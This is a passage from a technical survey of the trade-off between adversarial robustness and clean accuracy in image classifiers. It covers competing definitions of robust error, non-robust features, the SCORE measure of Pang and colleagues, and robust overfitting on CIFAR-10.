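| Bayes-optimal | 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62.1% |
| Most robust | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35.0% |
| Always predicts the common class | none | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0% |

Under attack, the Bayes-optimal classifier does slightly worse than one that ignores the input. The most robust classifier gains 2.2 points of robust accuracy but loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy, with the whole loss falling on the rare class. The attack makes the features less informative, so the classifier should give more weight to the class frequencies. In this example, odds of 4 to 1 shift the boundary as far as odds of 16 to 1 would without an attacker.

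Equal class frequencies prevent the trade-off only in the two-class model, so this result may still be relevant to CIFAR-10, which has the same number of photographs in every class. Dobriban and colleagues also analyse three classes whose means lie along a line. They show that, among classifiers that assign each class one interval of the line, the most robust one never predicts the middle class if that class is rare enough. An interval narrower than twice epsilon is useless under attack because the attacker can push every input out of it.

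Ignoring a class can improve robust accuracy even when that class makes up a third of the data. Suppose three equally common classes have means −1, 0 and 1, and epsilon is 0.3. The Bayes-optimal classifier puts its boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5, which gives 58.9% clean and 43.9% robust accuracy. A classifier that never predicts the middle class and puts its only boundary at 0 has 56.1% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy. Dobriban and colleagues' general statement that balanced classes have no trade-off therefore doesn't extend to three classes.

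The shape of the perturbation set also matters. A Euclidean attacker shortens μ without changing its direction, so the boundary between two balanced classes does not move. Under the maximum norm, the attacker can reduce every coordinate of μ by epsilon. Dobriban and colleagues show that the most robust linear classifier then subtracts epsilon from the size of each coordinate and ignores any coordinate smaller than epsilon. This usually changes the direction of μ, so this classifier can differ from the Bayes-optimal one even with two balanced classes.

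For example, let one coordinate of μ be 1 and another hundred be 0.2, with epsilon also 0.2. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses all 101 features and has 98.7% clean and 64.0% robust accuracy. The most robust linear classifier uses only the large coordinate and has 84.1% clean and 78.8% robust accuracy. This conflict between strong and weak features does not depend on the two-valued feature that Tsipras and colleagues used. It still requires overlapping, normally distributed classes, so some clean errors are unavoidable.

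### How far the decision boundary has to move

These examples show that a cost can exist at a particular epsilon. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, from October 2026, concerns how fast the most robust classifier approaches the Bayes-optimal one as epsilon shrinks. It covers two-class problems in which the classifier may divide the input space in any way, so the difference between the two classifiers can't be due to a limited model.

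The paper compares the regions that each classifier assigns to class 1 using the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. An earlier bound by two of the same authors was ε^(1/(d+2)), which hardly shrinks with ε when the dimension d is large.

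The two rates reflect how robust error depends on the boundary's length. An attacker can overturn correct predictions within ε of the boundary, so a longer boundary usually means more robust error. The most robust classifier shortens the boundary by cutting across its corners. In two dimensions, cutting a corner back by a distance r shortens the boundary enough to reduce robust error by an amount proportional to εr, but the inputs this misclassifies add error proportional to r³. The net reduction is largest when r is proportional to √ε. A smooth boundary has no corners to cut and moves only by an amount proportional to ε.

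The theorem bounds distance, but its assumptions also allow an estimate of the lost accuracy. Close to the Bayes-optimal boundary, the two classes are almost equally probable, so misclassifying a thin strip there lowers accuracy only slightly. If a smooth boundary moves by an amount proportional to ε, the clean accuracy lost near it is at most proportional to ε². The 20% example is consistent with this bound, since reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the loss of clean accuracy from 2.5 points to about 0.01.

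This is consistent with Theorem 2.1. On a fixed distribution, the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe also fades as epsilon shrinks. With their 900 weak features, the averaging classifier is more robust than the strong feature once epsilon falls below about 0.04. But they can choose a distribution with more weak features for each smaller epsilon, and the constant in the 2026 theorem depends on the distribution. A small epsilon therefore guarantees a small loss of accuracy only if it is small compared with the scale on which the class probabilities change.

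The theorem relies heavily on the regularity assumptions that each class has a continuous density, that inputs can occur anywhere in the space, and that the difference between the two densities grows at least in proportion to distance from the boundary. Photographs probably violate the second assumption, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise and would never appear in a dataset.

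The paper's version for finite data is even further from practice. It requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) samples, where C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and an epsilon of 8/255, even C = 1.5 gives a number with almost 7,000 digits. The result is good evidence that, in principle, robustness needn't reduce accuracy much on well-behaved distributions, but it is weak evidence about what a model trained on 50,000 photographs can achieve.

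### Non-robust features in real images

Theorem 2.1 would be relevant to photographs if they contained patterns like its weak features, which predict the class but which a small perturbation can reverse. Researchers call these non-robust features. Tsipras and colleagues looked for them in MNIST by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on epsilon, much as the theory predicts.

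Standard training on only the few most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This closely matches the constructed distribution, but the result comes from linear classifiers on a simple task. A deep network can combine pixels in ways that correlations of single pixels don't capture. Some weak correlations may also be accidents of a finite training set.

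Tsipras and colleagues offer visual evidence from deep networks. They computed which pixels most affect the loss, and these tended to follow the edges of objects for adversarially trained networks but looked like noise for standard ones. They also attacked both kinds of network with much larger perturbations than those used in training. The altered images often resembled the wrong class if the network was adversarially trained, but looked like noisy copies of the original if it wasn't. The two kinds of network evidently rely on different patterns, but the pictures can't show whether the noisy-looking patterns help to classify new photographs.

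Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested that in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For each CIFAR-10 training photograph, they chose a class at random, perturbed the photograph slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog, so most of the dataset looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

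It seems the new network could have learned this only from the perturbations, because the visible content had no systematic relation to the labels. In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues gave every photograph in a class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently answer wrongly. The new network still got about 44% of ordinary test photographs right. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs and help to classify them.

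Later work narrowed the conclusion. In a published discussion of the paper, Gabriel Goh found that some of the accuracy in the random version could come from traces of robust features in the perturbations, though this affected the stricter version much less. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled a network but from which a new network learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to exploit quirks of one network instead of real patterns in the data.

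Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised another objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that non-robust features lose much of their usefulness in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. They concluded that these features are closer to shortcuts for supervised classification than to generally useful descriptions of images.

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports at most part of the argument for an unavoidable cost. It shows that standard networks can gain accuracy from non-robust features, but Theorem 2.1 also requires that robust features alone be insufficient for perfect accuracy, which is why it assumes p < 1. Tsipras and colleagues note that a perfectly robust and accurate classifier might exist for a benchmark even if standard networks rely on non-robust features, in which case adversarial training could lower accuracy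 by taking those features away. The loss would then come from not learning the robust features well enough, and better training, more data or a larger network might remove it.

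## Definitions that let the correct label change under perturbation

Theorem 2.1 requires the classifier to keep the original label even after the attacker has made the input look like one from the other class. Several papers object that the correct label may have changed along with the input, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. Their definitions deal only with hard labels, whereas SCORE applies a similar idea to label distributions.

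### What to compare the prediction with

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the existing definitions by what they compare with ŷ(x'), the prediction at the altered input. The paper assumes that every input x has a single true label c(x). *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies two of the same definitions under other names.

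| Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Name in Gourdeau and colleagues | Risk | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | none | $\Pr_x[\exists x' \in B(x): \hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x)]$ | none |
| Corrupted instance | Constant in the ball | $\Pr_x[\exists x' \in B(x): \hat{y}(x') \neq c(x)]$ | at x |
| Error region | Exact in the ball | $\Pr_x[\exists x' \in B(x): \hat{y}(x') \neq c(x')]$ | at every point of B(x) |

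When labels are deterministic, corrupted-instance risk is the 0-1 form of the standard robust error. It equals the error-region risk if the true label never changes within B(x). If the classifier is also right on every unaltered input, all three risks are equal. Diochnos and colleagues accept both assumptions for images that look alike to people, but not in general.

The risks can differ completely if the perturbation changes the true label. In one of Gourdeau and colleagues' examples, the input is a string of bits and the label indicates whether the number of ones is odd, so flipping any bit changes the label. If an attacker can flip one bit, a classifier that labels every string correctly has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has a risk of 50% on random strings. Their error-region risks are 0% and 100%, respectively.

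Error-region risk is sometimes stricter than the prediction-change measure. Diochnos and colleagues analyse rules that output 1 only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires two bits, and the learned rule requires those two and 18 others. On random strings, their formula gives an average of ten flips to change the learned rule's output. Reaching a string that the learned rule gets wrong takes only about one flip on average, because setting the two shared bits to 1 is nearly always enough. The true label is then 1, while the learned rule still outputs 0. The prediction-change measure therefore rates the learned rule as very robust, even though its output usually stays at 0 when the true label changes to 1.

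Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because only it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered input. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer it, because under it a perfect classifier has no risk. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) is more cautious and thinks the choice should depend on the learning problem.

### A reference classifier

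Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that the apparent trade-off comes from an inexact definition of an adversarial perturbation. Their definition uses a reference classifier g, for example human vision. Moving x to a point x' in B(x) counts as adversarial only if

$$\hat{y}(x) = g(x), \qquad g(x') = g(x), \qquad \hat{y}(x') \neq g(x).$$

The classifier must agree with the reference at x, because a disagreement there is an ordinary error. The reference must give x and x' the same label, and the classifier must change its answer anyway. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such an x' exists. Suggala and colleagues add it to the clean error with a weight λ:

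$$R_{\mathrm{clean}} + \lambda R_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

Their Theorem 1 shows that if g is a Bayes-optimal classifier and the learner may choose any function, every classifier that minimises the sum is also Bayes-optimal, whatever the value of λ. For 0-1 loss, the proof is that g has the lowest possible clean error and zero adversarial risk, because any perturbation that changes its prediction also changes the correct label. It therefore minimises both terms, and any other minimiser must match it on both. The result also holds for logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, if the class probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from one half.

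In the two-point example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the Bayes-optimal classifier had 100% robust error under the standard definition. If that classifier is the reference, moving a to b changes the reference label, so the attack doesn't count. The classifier's robust error is then just its 20% clean error, compared with 40% for always predicting class 1.

Diochnos and colleagues describe Suggala and colleagues' definition as a hybrid because it counts an error only if the prediction at x' is wrong for both x and x'. It is therefore less strict than the error-region definition, which also counts an error when the reference label changes but the classifier keeps predicting the original one.

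Ordinary training can be insufficient even when there is no trade-off. Suggala and colleagues show that a classifier can be very close to the highest clean accuracy and still have an adversarial risk above 95%. For example, suppose one feature has mean 3 for one class and −3 for the other, with variance one, and 10,000 other features are noise with the same variance. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses the sign of the useful feature and is right 99.87% of the time. Another classifier multiplies that feature by 3 and gives each noise feature a weight of 0.01. Its clean accuracy is 99.78%, but shifting every noise feature by 0.18 cuts this to about 0.2%. These attacks still count as adversarial under the new definition because the Bayes-optimal label doesn't depend on the noise features.

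Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 depends on the choice of reference g. If g isn't Bayes-optimal, the Bayes-optimal classifier minimises the clean error, while g minimises the adversarial risk. The trade-off then returns, and λ determines how far the best classifier moves from the Bayes-optimal one towards g.

### The margin condition

Suggala and colleagues also ask when the older definition would cost nothing. Their answer is the margin condition, which requires that the Bayes-optimal label y* almost never change within B(x):

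$$\Pr_x\big[\exists x' \in B(x): y^*(x') \neq y^*(x)\big] = 0.$$

Theorem 2 drops the requirement that g(x') equal g(x) and shows that the minimisers are still Bayes-optimal if the reference is a Bayes-optimal classifier that meets the margin condition. Theorem 3 extends this to the labels in the data, and with λ = 1 the sum is then exactly the standard robust error. For 0-1 loss, the minimisers are Bayes-optimal because a Bayes-optimal classifier that meets the condition has no boundary error. Its robust error therefore equals its clean error, which is the lowest robust error any classifier can have.

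Pang and colleagues make essentially this assumption about the hard labels of photographs, so Theorem 3 supports the claim that the standard definition alone can't explain the loss of accuracy.

Theorem 4 covers the opposite case. If no Bayes-optimal classifier meets the margin condition, then for every λ above some threshold the minimisers aren't Bayes-optimal. On the line of ten alternating intervals, an attacker who could move inputs by 0.01 caused no trade-off under the standard robust error, which has λ = 1, even though 18% of inputs violated the condition. For any larger λ, moving each boundary by 0.01 lowers the objective, because it removes one point of boundary error for every point of clean error it adds.

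Suggala and colleagues tested the condition on two squares with a gap of 2 between them. The more probable class had probability 0.7 in each square, so the lowest possible clean error was 30%. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 samples with the older definition and maximum-norm attacks. Clean error stayed at 30% for every ε up to 1, but could rise for larger ε if λ was large. The limit is 1, half the gap, because beyond it an attacker can move inputs from both squares to the same point. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, likewise note that corrupted-instance risk can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart.

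Suggala and colleagues leave open the empirical question of whether photographs meet the condition. They cite a user study by Sharif and colleagues, which suggests that CIFAR-10 fails the condition for maximum-norm perturbations above 0.1. That is about 25 colour levels, three times the usual bound. Gourdeau thinks, from looking at examples rather than measuring, that the condition generally holds for CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs are well separated, but not necessarily for MNIST, where a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

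### A radius for each input

The margin condition fails if the classes come too close together anywhere that inputs occur with positive probability, even if they are far apart everywhere else. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) therefore measure how badly it fails using the margin rate, which is the share of inputs within distance r of the Bayes-optimal decision boundary. If the margin rate is 1%, the classifier with the lowest standard robust error loses at most one percentage point of clean accuracy. This bound can be loose. In the ten-interval example, the margin rate at r = 0.01 is 18%, but the loss of accuracy is zero.

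A single radius can also be too small for some inputs. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four possible inputs, at (−1, 0.9), (−1, 1.1), (1, 0.9) and (1, 2). The two at height 0.9 belong to one class and the two higher ones to the other. The left-hand pair is only 0.2 apart, so the radius can't exceed 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is robust at that radius, but it is only 0.1 from the lower right-hand point, even though the nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away.

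One proposal makes the robustness requirement at each input depend on the Bayes-optimal classifier. An input counts as an error if the classifier mislabels it, or if the classifier's prediction changes anywhere inside the largest ball around it on which the Bayes-optimal prediction stays the same. Under this definition, the Bayes-optimal classifier has no errors beyond its clean errors. In the four-point example, the required radius is 0.1 on the left and can be more than five times as large on the right.

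The Bayes-optimal label is arbitrary wherever there is no data, which may be much of the space. Chowdhury and Urner give each empty point the label of the nearest class region. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently chose the same rule. For each possible input x, they require the classifier to give the same answer at x and at every point closer to x than to any possible input of the other class. These regions needn't be balls, since with one possible input in each class, each region is the half of the space closer to its input.

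Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their extended Bayes-optimal classifier meets this requirement without losing clean accuracy. They also state that enlarging all the regions at once would reduce that accuracy. This second claim requires some restriction on the regions' shape, because otherwise each region could include every point the classifier assigns to the same class.

Both proposals remove the conflict by requiring less robustness where the classes are close, but an attacker has no reason to make smaller changes there. Adaptive radii are a sensible training target because they don't force a classifier to give up correct answers, but they don't protect somebody who faces an attacker with a fixed budget.

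### The verdicts on strong and weak features

The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed provides a test for all of these definitions. The numbers are the same as before: p = 0.95, 900 weak features with means of 0.1 or −0.1, and an epsilon of 0.2. If m is the average of the weak features, the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts the sign of

$$180\,m + 2.94\,x_1,$$

which is the logarithm of the odds in favour of class +1. Suppose the attacker changes only the weak features, so that every altered input is one the distribution could have produced.

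The table compares the Bayes-optimal classifier with one that uses only the strong feature. When a definition needs a reference, the reference is either the Bayes-optimal classifier or a person who sees only the strong feature.

| Measure | Source of the correct label | Bayes-optimal classifier | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | Data | 0.05% | 5% |
| Standard robust error | Data | 99.4% | 5% |
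| Prediction-change risk | None | 99.4% | 0% |
| Error-region risk | Bayes-optimal classifier | 0% | 99.4% |
| Error-region risk | Person | 99.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial risk in Suggala and colleagues | Bayes-optimal classifier | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial risk in Suggala and colleagues | Person | 94.4% | 0% |

When the Bayes-optimal classifier defines the correct label, the trade-off disappears, because the most accurate classifier also has no adversarial risk, by Theorem 1. Under this error-region definition, the classifier that uses only the strong feature is the less robust of the two, the reverse of the standard result. The attacker can nearly always shift the weak features enough to change the Bayes-optimal label, while that classifier's prediction stays the same.

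The Bayes-optimal classifier is no more stable under this definition. Shifting every weak feature by 0.2 still changes its answer on 99.4% of inputs, but the definition counts all of those changes as correct. The adaptive definitions have a similar effect because they reduce the radius. For a typical input, Chowdhury and Urner's definition requires a constant answer only for shifts of up to about 0.12 in the weak features, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's only for shifts of up to about half that.

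The trade-off returns when the person is the reference. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, so the person's label stays the same, and almost every change in the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer counts as an error. The strong-feature classifier does better than the Bayes-optimal one on Suggala and colleagues' sum once λ exceeds about 0.05, even though its clean accuracy is almost five points lower.

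### Who supplies the correct label

Theorem 2.1 and Theorem 1 are both true of this distribution, but they use different definitions of the correct label for an altered input.

An attacker takes a typical input with label +1 and a strong feature of +1, and moves the average of its weak features from 0.1 to −0.1. If the resulting input had occurred naturally, the odds would be more than three million to one that its label was −1. But the attacker made it from an input whose label was +1.

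Which answer is correct depends on what the label describes. If the input is a medical scan and the label is whether the patient has a disease, altering the scan doesn't change the patient's condition, so the original label is still correct. A classifier that follows the altered evidence makes a harmful mistake. Diochnos and colleagues make the same point about the name "corrupted instance", which reflects the goal of finding the original input's label from a corrupted copy. If the label instead describes the picture itself, such as which digit it shows, a large enough change to the picture changes the label.

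Suggala and colleagues defend the Bayes-optimal reference by arguing that people usually both supply the labels and judge robustness, which would make a person the Bayes-optimal classifier. If labels depend only on what people see, and people can't see changes within B(x), then the label probabilities don't change there either, so in principle robustness needn't reduce accuracy even under the standard definition. In the constructed distribution, if a person labelled inputs by the strong feature, that feature would always match the label, so p would be 1, which Theorem 2.1 excludes.

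The argument is weaker if labels contain information that people can't see in the image. A photographer may know which species of bird is in a blurred picture, and a biopsy may reveal a tumour that no radiologist can find on the scan. Faint patterns in the pixels could then improve clean accuracy even though they mean nothing to a human viewer. Tsipras and colleagues observe that people score below machines on some benchmarks, which suggests that people and benchmark labels sometimes disagree, although carelessness or unfamiliar classes could also explain the lower scores.

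Suggala and colleagues have the stronger argument for image datasets labelled by people who looked at the same pixels, and most of the accuracy loss there must have another cause. When labels record a fact about the world, the trade-off can be real, and redefining robust error would only hide it.

### Labels that nobody has collected

Another objection to error-region risk is practical, because computing it requires the true label at every point of B(x), while standard robust error requires only the label of x, which the dataset provides. Gourdeau and colleagues, who favour the definition, call this an obvious disadvantage. At the usual CIFAR-10 bound, each colour value has up to 17 possible levels, so the number of images in B(x) can have almost 3,800 digits.

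Training data may not even contain the necessary information. In another example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the first two bits of every training input are equal, and the true label is one of those bits, but no amount of data can show which. An attacker who flips either bit makes the two possible rules disagree, so the learner's error-region risk is at least 50% under at least one of them.

One reply is that a definition needn't be easy to compute. Diochnos and colleagues separate what a risk means from how people estimate it, and allow other definitions as approximations when c(x') is unknown. This is reasonable where the true label seldom changes within B(x). But the approximation is then the standard robust error, so the new definition changes how people interpret the result but not how they train models.

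Another approach, studied by Gourdeau, is to let the learner request the label of any point near a training example. For rules that require certain bits to be 1, the amount of data needed still grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip. In a stronger version, the learner can ask whether its rule is right throughout a region around a training example, and it gets a counterexample if the rule is wrong. This makes robust learning possible for any distribution if the region is as large as the attacker's, but for many families of rules it is impossible if the region is smaller. A person couldn't answer such a question about a photograph, because it covers every image in B(x).

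Chowdhury and Urner avoid new labels by giving each training point its own radius, equal to half the distance to the nearest training point with a different label. Balls around points with different labels then never overlap. They prove that if labels aren't random, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest point still approaches perfect clean accuracy when trained on points drawn from these balls. However, the amount of data the theorem assumes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and their experiments use only small synthetic datasets.

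Half the distance is also only a guess at where the true boundary lies. If two training points on a line are at 0 and 1 and the label really changes at 0.2, the ball around 0 reaches 0.5 and gives the wrong label to every point between 0.2 and 0.5. More data would correct this, as it would for the methods Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri analyse. They prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers approach the ideal classifier they define if the number of neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size, and that kernel classifiers, which weight training points by distance, do so under similar conditions. These results describe the limit of unlimited data, so they offer little assurance for a training set of 50,000 photographs.

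Suggala and colleagues suggest using another network, trained on plenty of related data, as a stand-in for the reference. This is the most practical reply, since a network can label any number of altered images. But an ordinary network's labels are least reliable on adversarially altered images. If the stand-in isn't Bayes-optimal on those images, Theorem 1 no longer applies, and training may again have to trade clean accuracy for agreement with the reference.

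## The self-consistent robust error and local equivariance

The self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, does for whole label distributions what error-region risk does for hard labels.

### Replacing invariance with equivariance

The argument for SCORE starts from ordinary training, where a model that minimises cross-entropy on unlimited data outputs the true distribution p(·|x). That distribution is therefore the ideal model in supervised learning. Pang and colleagues think it should also be the ideal under a definition of robustness, and that no model should count as more robust than it. The standard robust error violated this in the two-point example, where it was lower for a model that outputs 0.75 at both points than for the true probabilities.

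Pang and colleagues therefore replace local invariance with local equivariance, which requires the output at each x' to equal the correct output at x' itself. (In group theory, the word means something else.) The resulting error is

$$R_{\mathrm{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big].$$

SCORE differs from the KL form of the standard robust error only in that p takes x' instead of x. The true distribution therefore has a SCORE of zero, the lowest possible. Any other model with a SCORE of zero must match the true distribution throughout B(x) for almost every input x. Since x belongs to B(x), such a model also has the highest possible clean accuracy.

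When ε is small, the two requirements penalize slopes differently. Pang and colleagues measure the gap between two distributions by the l1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all classes. They show that SCORE is roughly the ordinary error plus 2ε times the average gap between the slopes of the true probability and the model's probability. In the same approximation of the standard robust error, the added term is 2ε times the average slope of the model's probability alone.

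For example, suppose the true probability of class 1 rises by 0.1 per unit of a one-dimensional input, and epsilon is 0.5. A model with the right probability and slope at x has a SCORE of zero there and a standard robust error of 0.1. If the model has the right probability but no slope, the two values swap. If labels are certain, the true slope is zero away from the class boundaries, so a flat output minimizes both errors there.

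SCORE doesn't require the correct answer to stay constant in B(x), so B(x) needn't be a small ball. Pang and colleagues suggest that it could contain any inputs similar in meaning to x.

### Toy runs with 60,000 and with six examples

In the one-dimensional experiment described earlier, SCORE recovered the true probability curve and the standard robust error didn't. The experiment used a network with two hidden layers, trained for 500 steps. Pang and colleagues attribute the small remaining gap between SCORE's curve and the true one to the network's limited capacity.

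They repeated the experiment with only six training pairs and added a third network, trained to minimise the ordinary error. They report that SCORE made better use of the six samples, because it combined worst-case training with the correct target.

This comparison favours SCORE, because the training program could look up the true probability at any point. The ordinary error and the standard robust error use the true probability only at the six inputs. SCORE can use it anywhere within one unit of each input, which covers up to 12 units of the line. Nobody has this extra information for photographs, so the run doesn't show that SCORE would need fewer training photographs. Pang and colleagues note that the shortage of data still affected the SCORE network.

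### Why nobody can minimise SCORE directly on images

To attack a network, a program needs to know how the loss changes as the pixels change. Under the standard robust error, only the network's output depends on x', so the program can compute the gradient from the network alone. Under SCORE, the correct answer depends on x' too. Pang and colleagues derive the gradient

$$\nabla_{x'} \mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p(y \mid x')\Big[-\nabla_{x'} \log q(y \mid x') + \nabla_{x'} \log p(y \mid x') \, \log\frac{p(y \mid x')}{q(y \mid x')}\Big].$$

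Differentiating the network gives the gradient of log q. The gradient of log p describes how the true probabilities change with each pixel, but a dataset of images and labels doesn't include a formula for p to differentiate.

Bayes' rule offers a way to estimate it:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

Statisticians call each term on the right-hand side a score, which gives the acronym its double meaning. Each gives the direction in which an image becomes more probable, either among images of class y or among all images. A generative model can learn these directions by score matching, for example by learning how to remove noise from images.

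Pang and colleagues trained such a model and found that it could generate high-quality images, but its estimates varied too much to be useful for training a classifier. The subtraction probably makes this worse, since an error in either term can be large compared with the difference between them. They set the approach aside but still consider it promising.

A good estimate of the gradient wouldn't be enough, because the formula and the loss that updates the weights both contain the true probabilities at x', while the dataset supplies only a single label at x. If an altered photograph could never occur naturally, the data distribution doesn't define those probabilities, and somebody would have to decide how to extend them, as Chowdhury and Urner did for hard labels.

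### Theorem 1 and the constant C

Pang and colleagues instead look for a bound on SCORE that they can compute. They replace the KL divergence with a true distance D. Unlike the KL divergence, a distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct route between two distributions is never longer than a route through a third. They then define

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big].$$

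C measures how much the true probabilities change within the perturbation set. It is also the standard robust error of the true distribution, and it doesn't depend on the model.

For any x and x', write p and p' for the true distributions at x and x', and q' for the model's output at x'. These three distributions form a triangle, and no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together:

$$\begin{aligned} D(p', q') &\le D(p, p') + D(p, q') \\ D(p, q') &\le D(p, p') + D(p', q') \\ D(p, p') &\le D(p, q') + D(p', q') \end{aligned}$$

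Now take the maximum over x' on both sides of each line. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so the inequalities still hold. Averaging over x turns D(p', q') into SCORE, D(p, q') into the standard robust error R, and D(p, p') into C. Together, the three lines then give Theorem 1:

$$|R - C| \;\le\; R_{\mathrm{SCORE}} \;\le\; R + C.$$

SCORE and the standard robust error are equal if C is zero and close if C is small. Nobody can compute C for photographs because it depends on the true probabilities. Pang and colleagues expect C to be larger for more complex datasets.

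If an image is clear enough that the probability of the correct class stays above 97% throughout B(x), any two distributions within B(x) differ by less than 0.06 in l1 distance, where the maximum is 2. The choice between the two definitions therefore matters mainly for photographs that are ambiguous or that a small change makes ambiguous.

### The two-point example in l1 distance

In the two-point example, the distributions are (0.9, 0.1) at a and (0.6, 0.4) at b. The distributions differ by 0.3 in each probability, so their l1 distance is 0.6. The attacker can always move to the other point, so C is also 0.6.

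| Output at a | Output at b | Standard robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The top row is the true distribution. As the outputs flatten towards 0.75, the standard robust error falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and SCORE rises from 0 to 0.3. In all four rows the two errors add up to C, so SCORE rises by as much as the standard robust error falls.

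The last row shows that this isn't a general rule. A model that outputs 0.5 everywhere, as an untrained network might, has a standard robust error of 0.5, which is already below C. Training it to output 0.75 everywhere lowers the standard robust error to 0.3 and SCORE from 0.8 to 0.3. Theorem 1 implies only that a model whose standard robust error is 0.1 below C must have a SCORE of at least 0.1. Once the standard robust error is below C, lowering it further can raise or lower SCORE, depending on where the model started.

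### Theorem 2 and squared error

Distances turn out to be poor training losses. The gradient of cross-entropy grows when a network gives the correct class a low probability, so training concentrates on examples it hasn't yet learned. A distance lacks this property, and Pang and colleagues got worse CIFAR-10 networks with distances than with the KL divergence. Their Theorem 2 therefore allows any increasing convex function φ of a distance:

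$$|R_{\mathrm{SCORE}} - C| \;\le\; \varphi^{-1}\big(R_{\varphi}\big),$$

where SCORE and C still use the plain distance D, and R_φ is the standard robust error with φ(D) as the loss.

The proof starts from the triangle inequalities, which imply that SCORE and C differ by at most R. Because φ is increasing, the attacker's best x' is the same under both losses. By Jensen's inequality, φ of an average is at most the average of φ, so φ(R) is at most R_φ.

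If D is the Euclidean distance between distributions and φ squares it, the loss is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities. Pang and colleagues use this loss instead of the KL divergence in their main image experiments.

The theorem is a weak reason to prefer squared error, because the KL divergence has a similar guarantee. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds the squared l1 distance by twice the KL divergence. Pang and colleagues use it to derive

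$$|R_{\mathrm{SCORE}} - C| \;\le\; \sqrt{2 R_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

with SCORE and C in l1 distance.

Lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity it bounds. In the two-point example, the true distribution has a KL robust error of 0.269, so the upper bound on its SCORE is 1.33. The flattened model has a KL robust error of 0.063, which lowers the bound to 0.96, but the actual SCORE rises from 0 to 0.3.

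In this example, squared error has the same minimiser as the KL divergence, because the mean of two numbers also minimises the average squared distance to them. The true distribution has a squared robust error of 0.18 and the flattened model 0.045. With squared error in TRADES and β = 1, the best outputs are 0.78 and 0.72, compared with 0.785 and 0.725 for the KL divergence, so squared error does not help restore local equivariance here. If it improves image classifiers, the reason may be something else, such as its milder penalty for confident mistakes, which is at most 2, whereas the KL divergence is unbounded.

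### Robust overfitting

Pang and colleagues also use the constant C to explain robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its robust error on test images was 43.2% shortly after they first reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, even though robust error on the training images keeps falling in such runs.

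Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. It made plain adversarial training about as robust as TRADES, whose reported robust error was 43.4%. For Euclidean perturbations of size 128/255, it reduced robust error from 31.1% to 28.4%.

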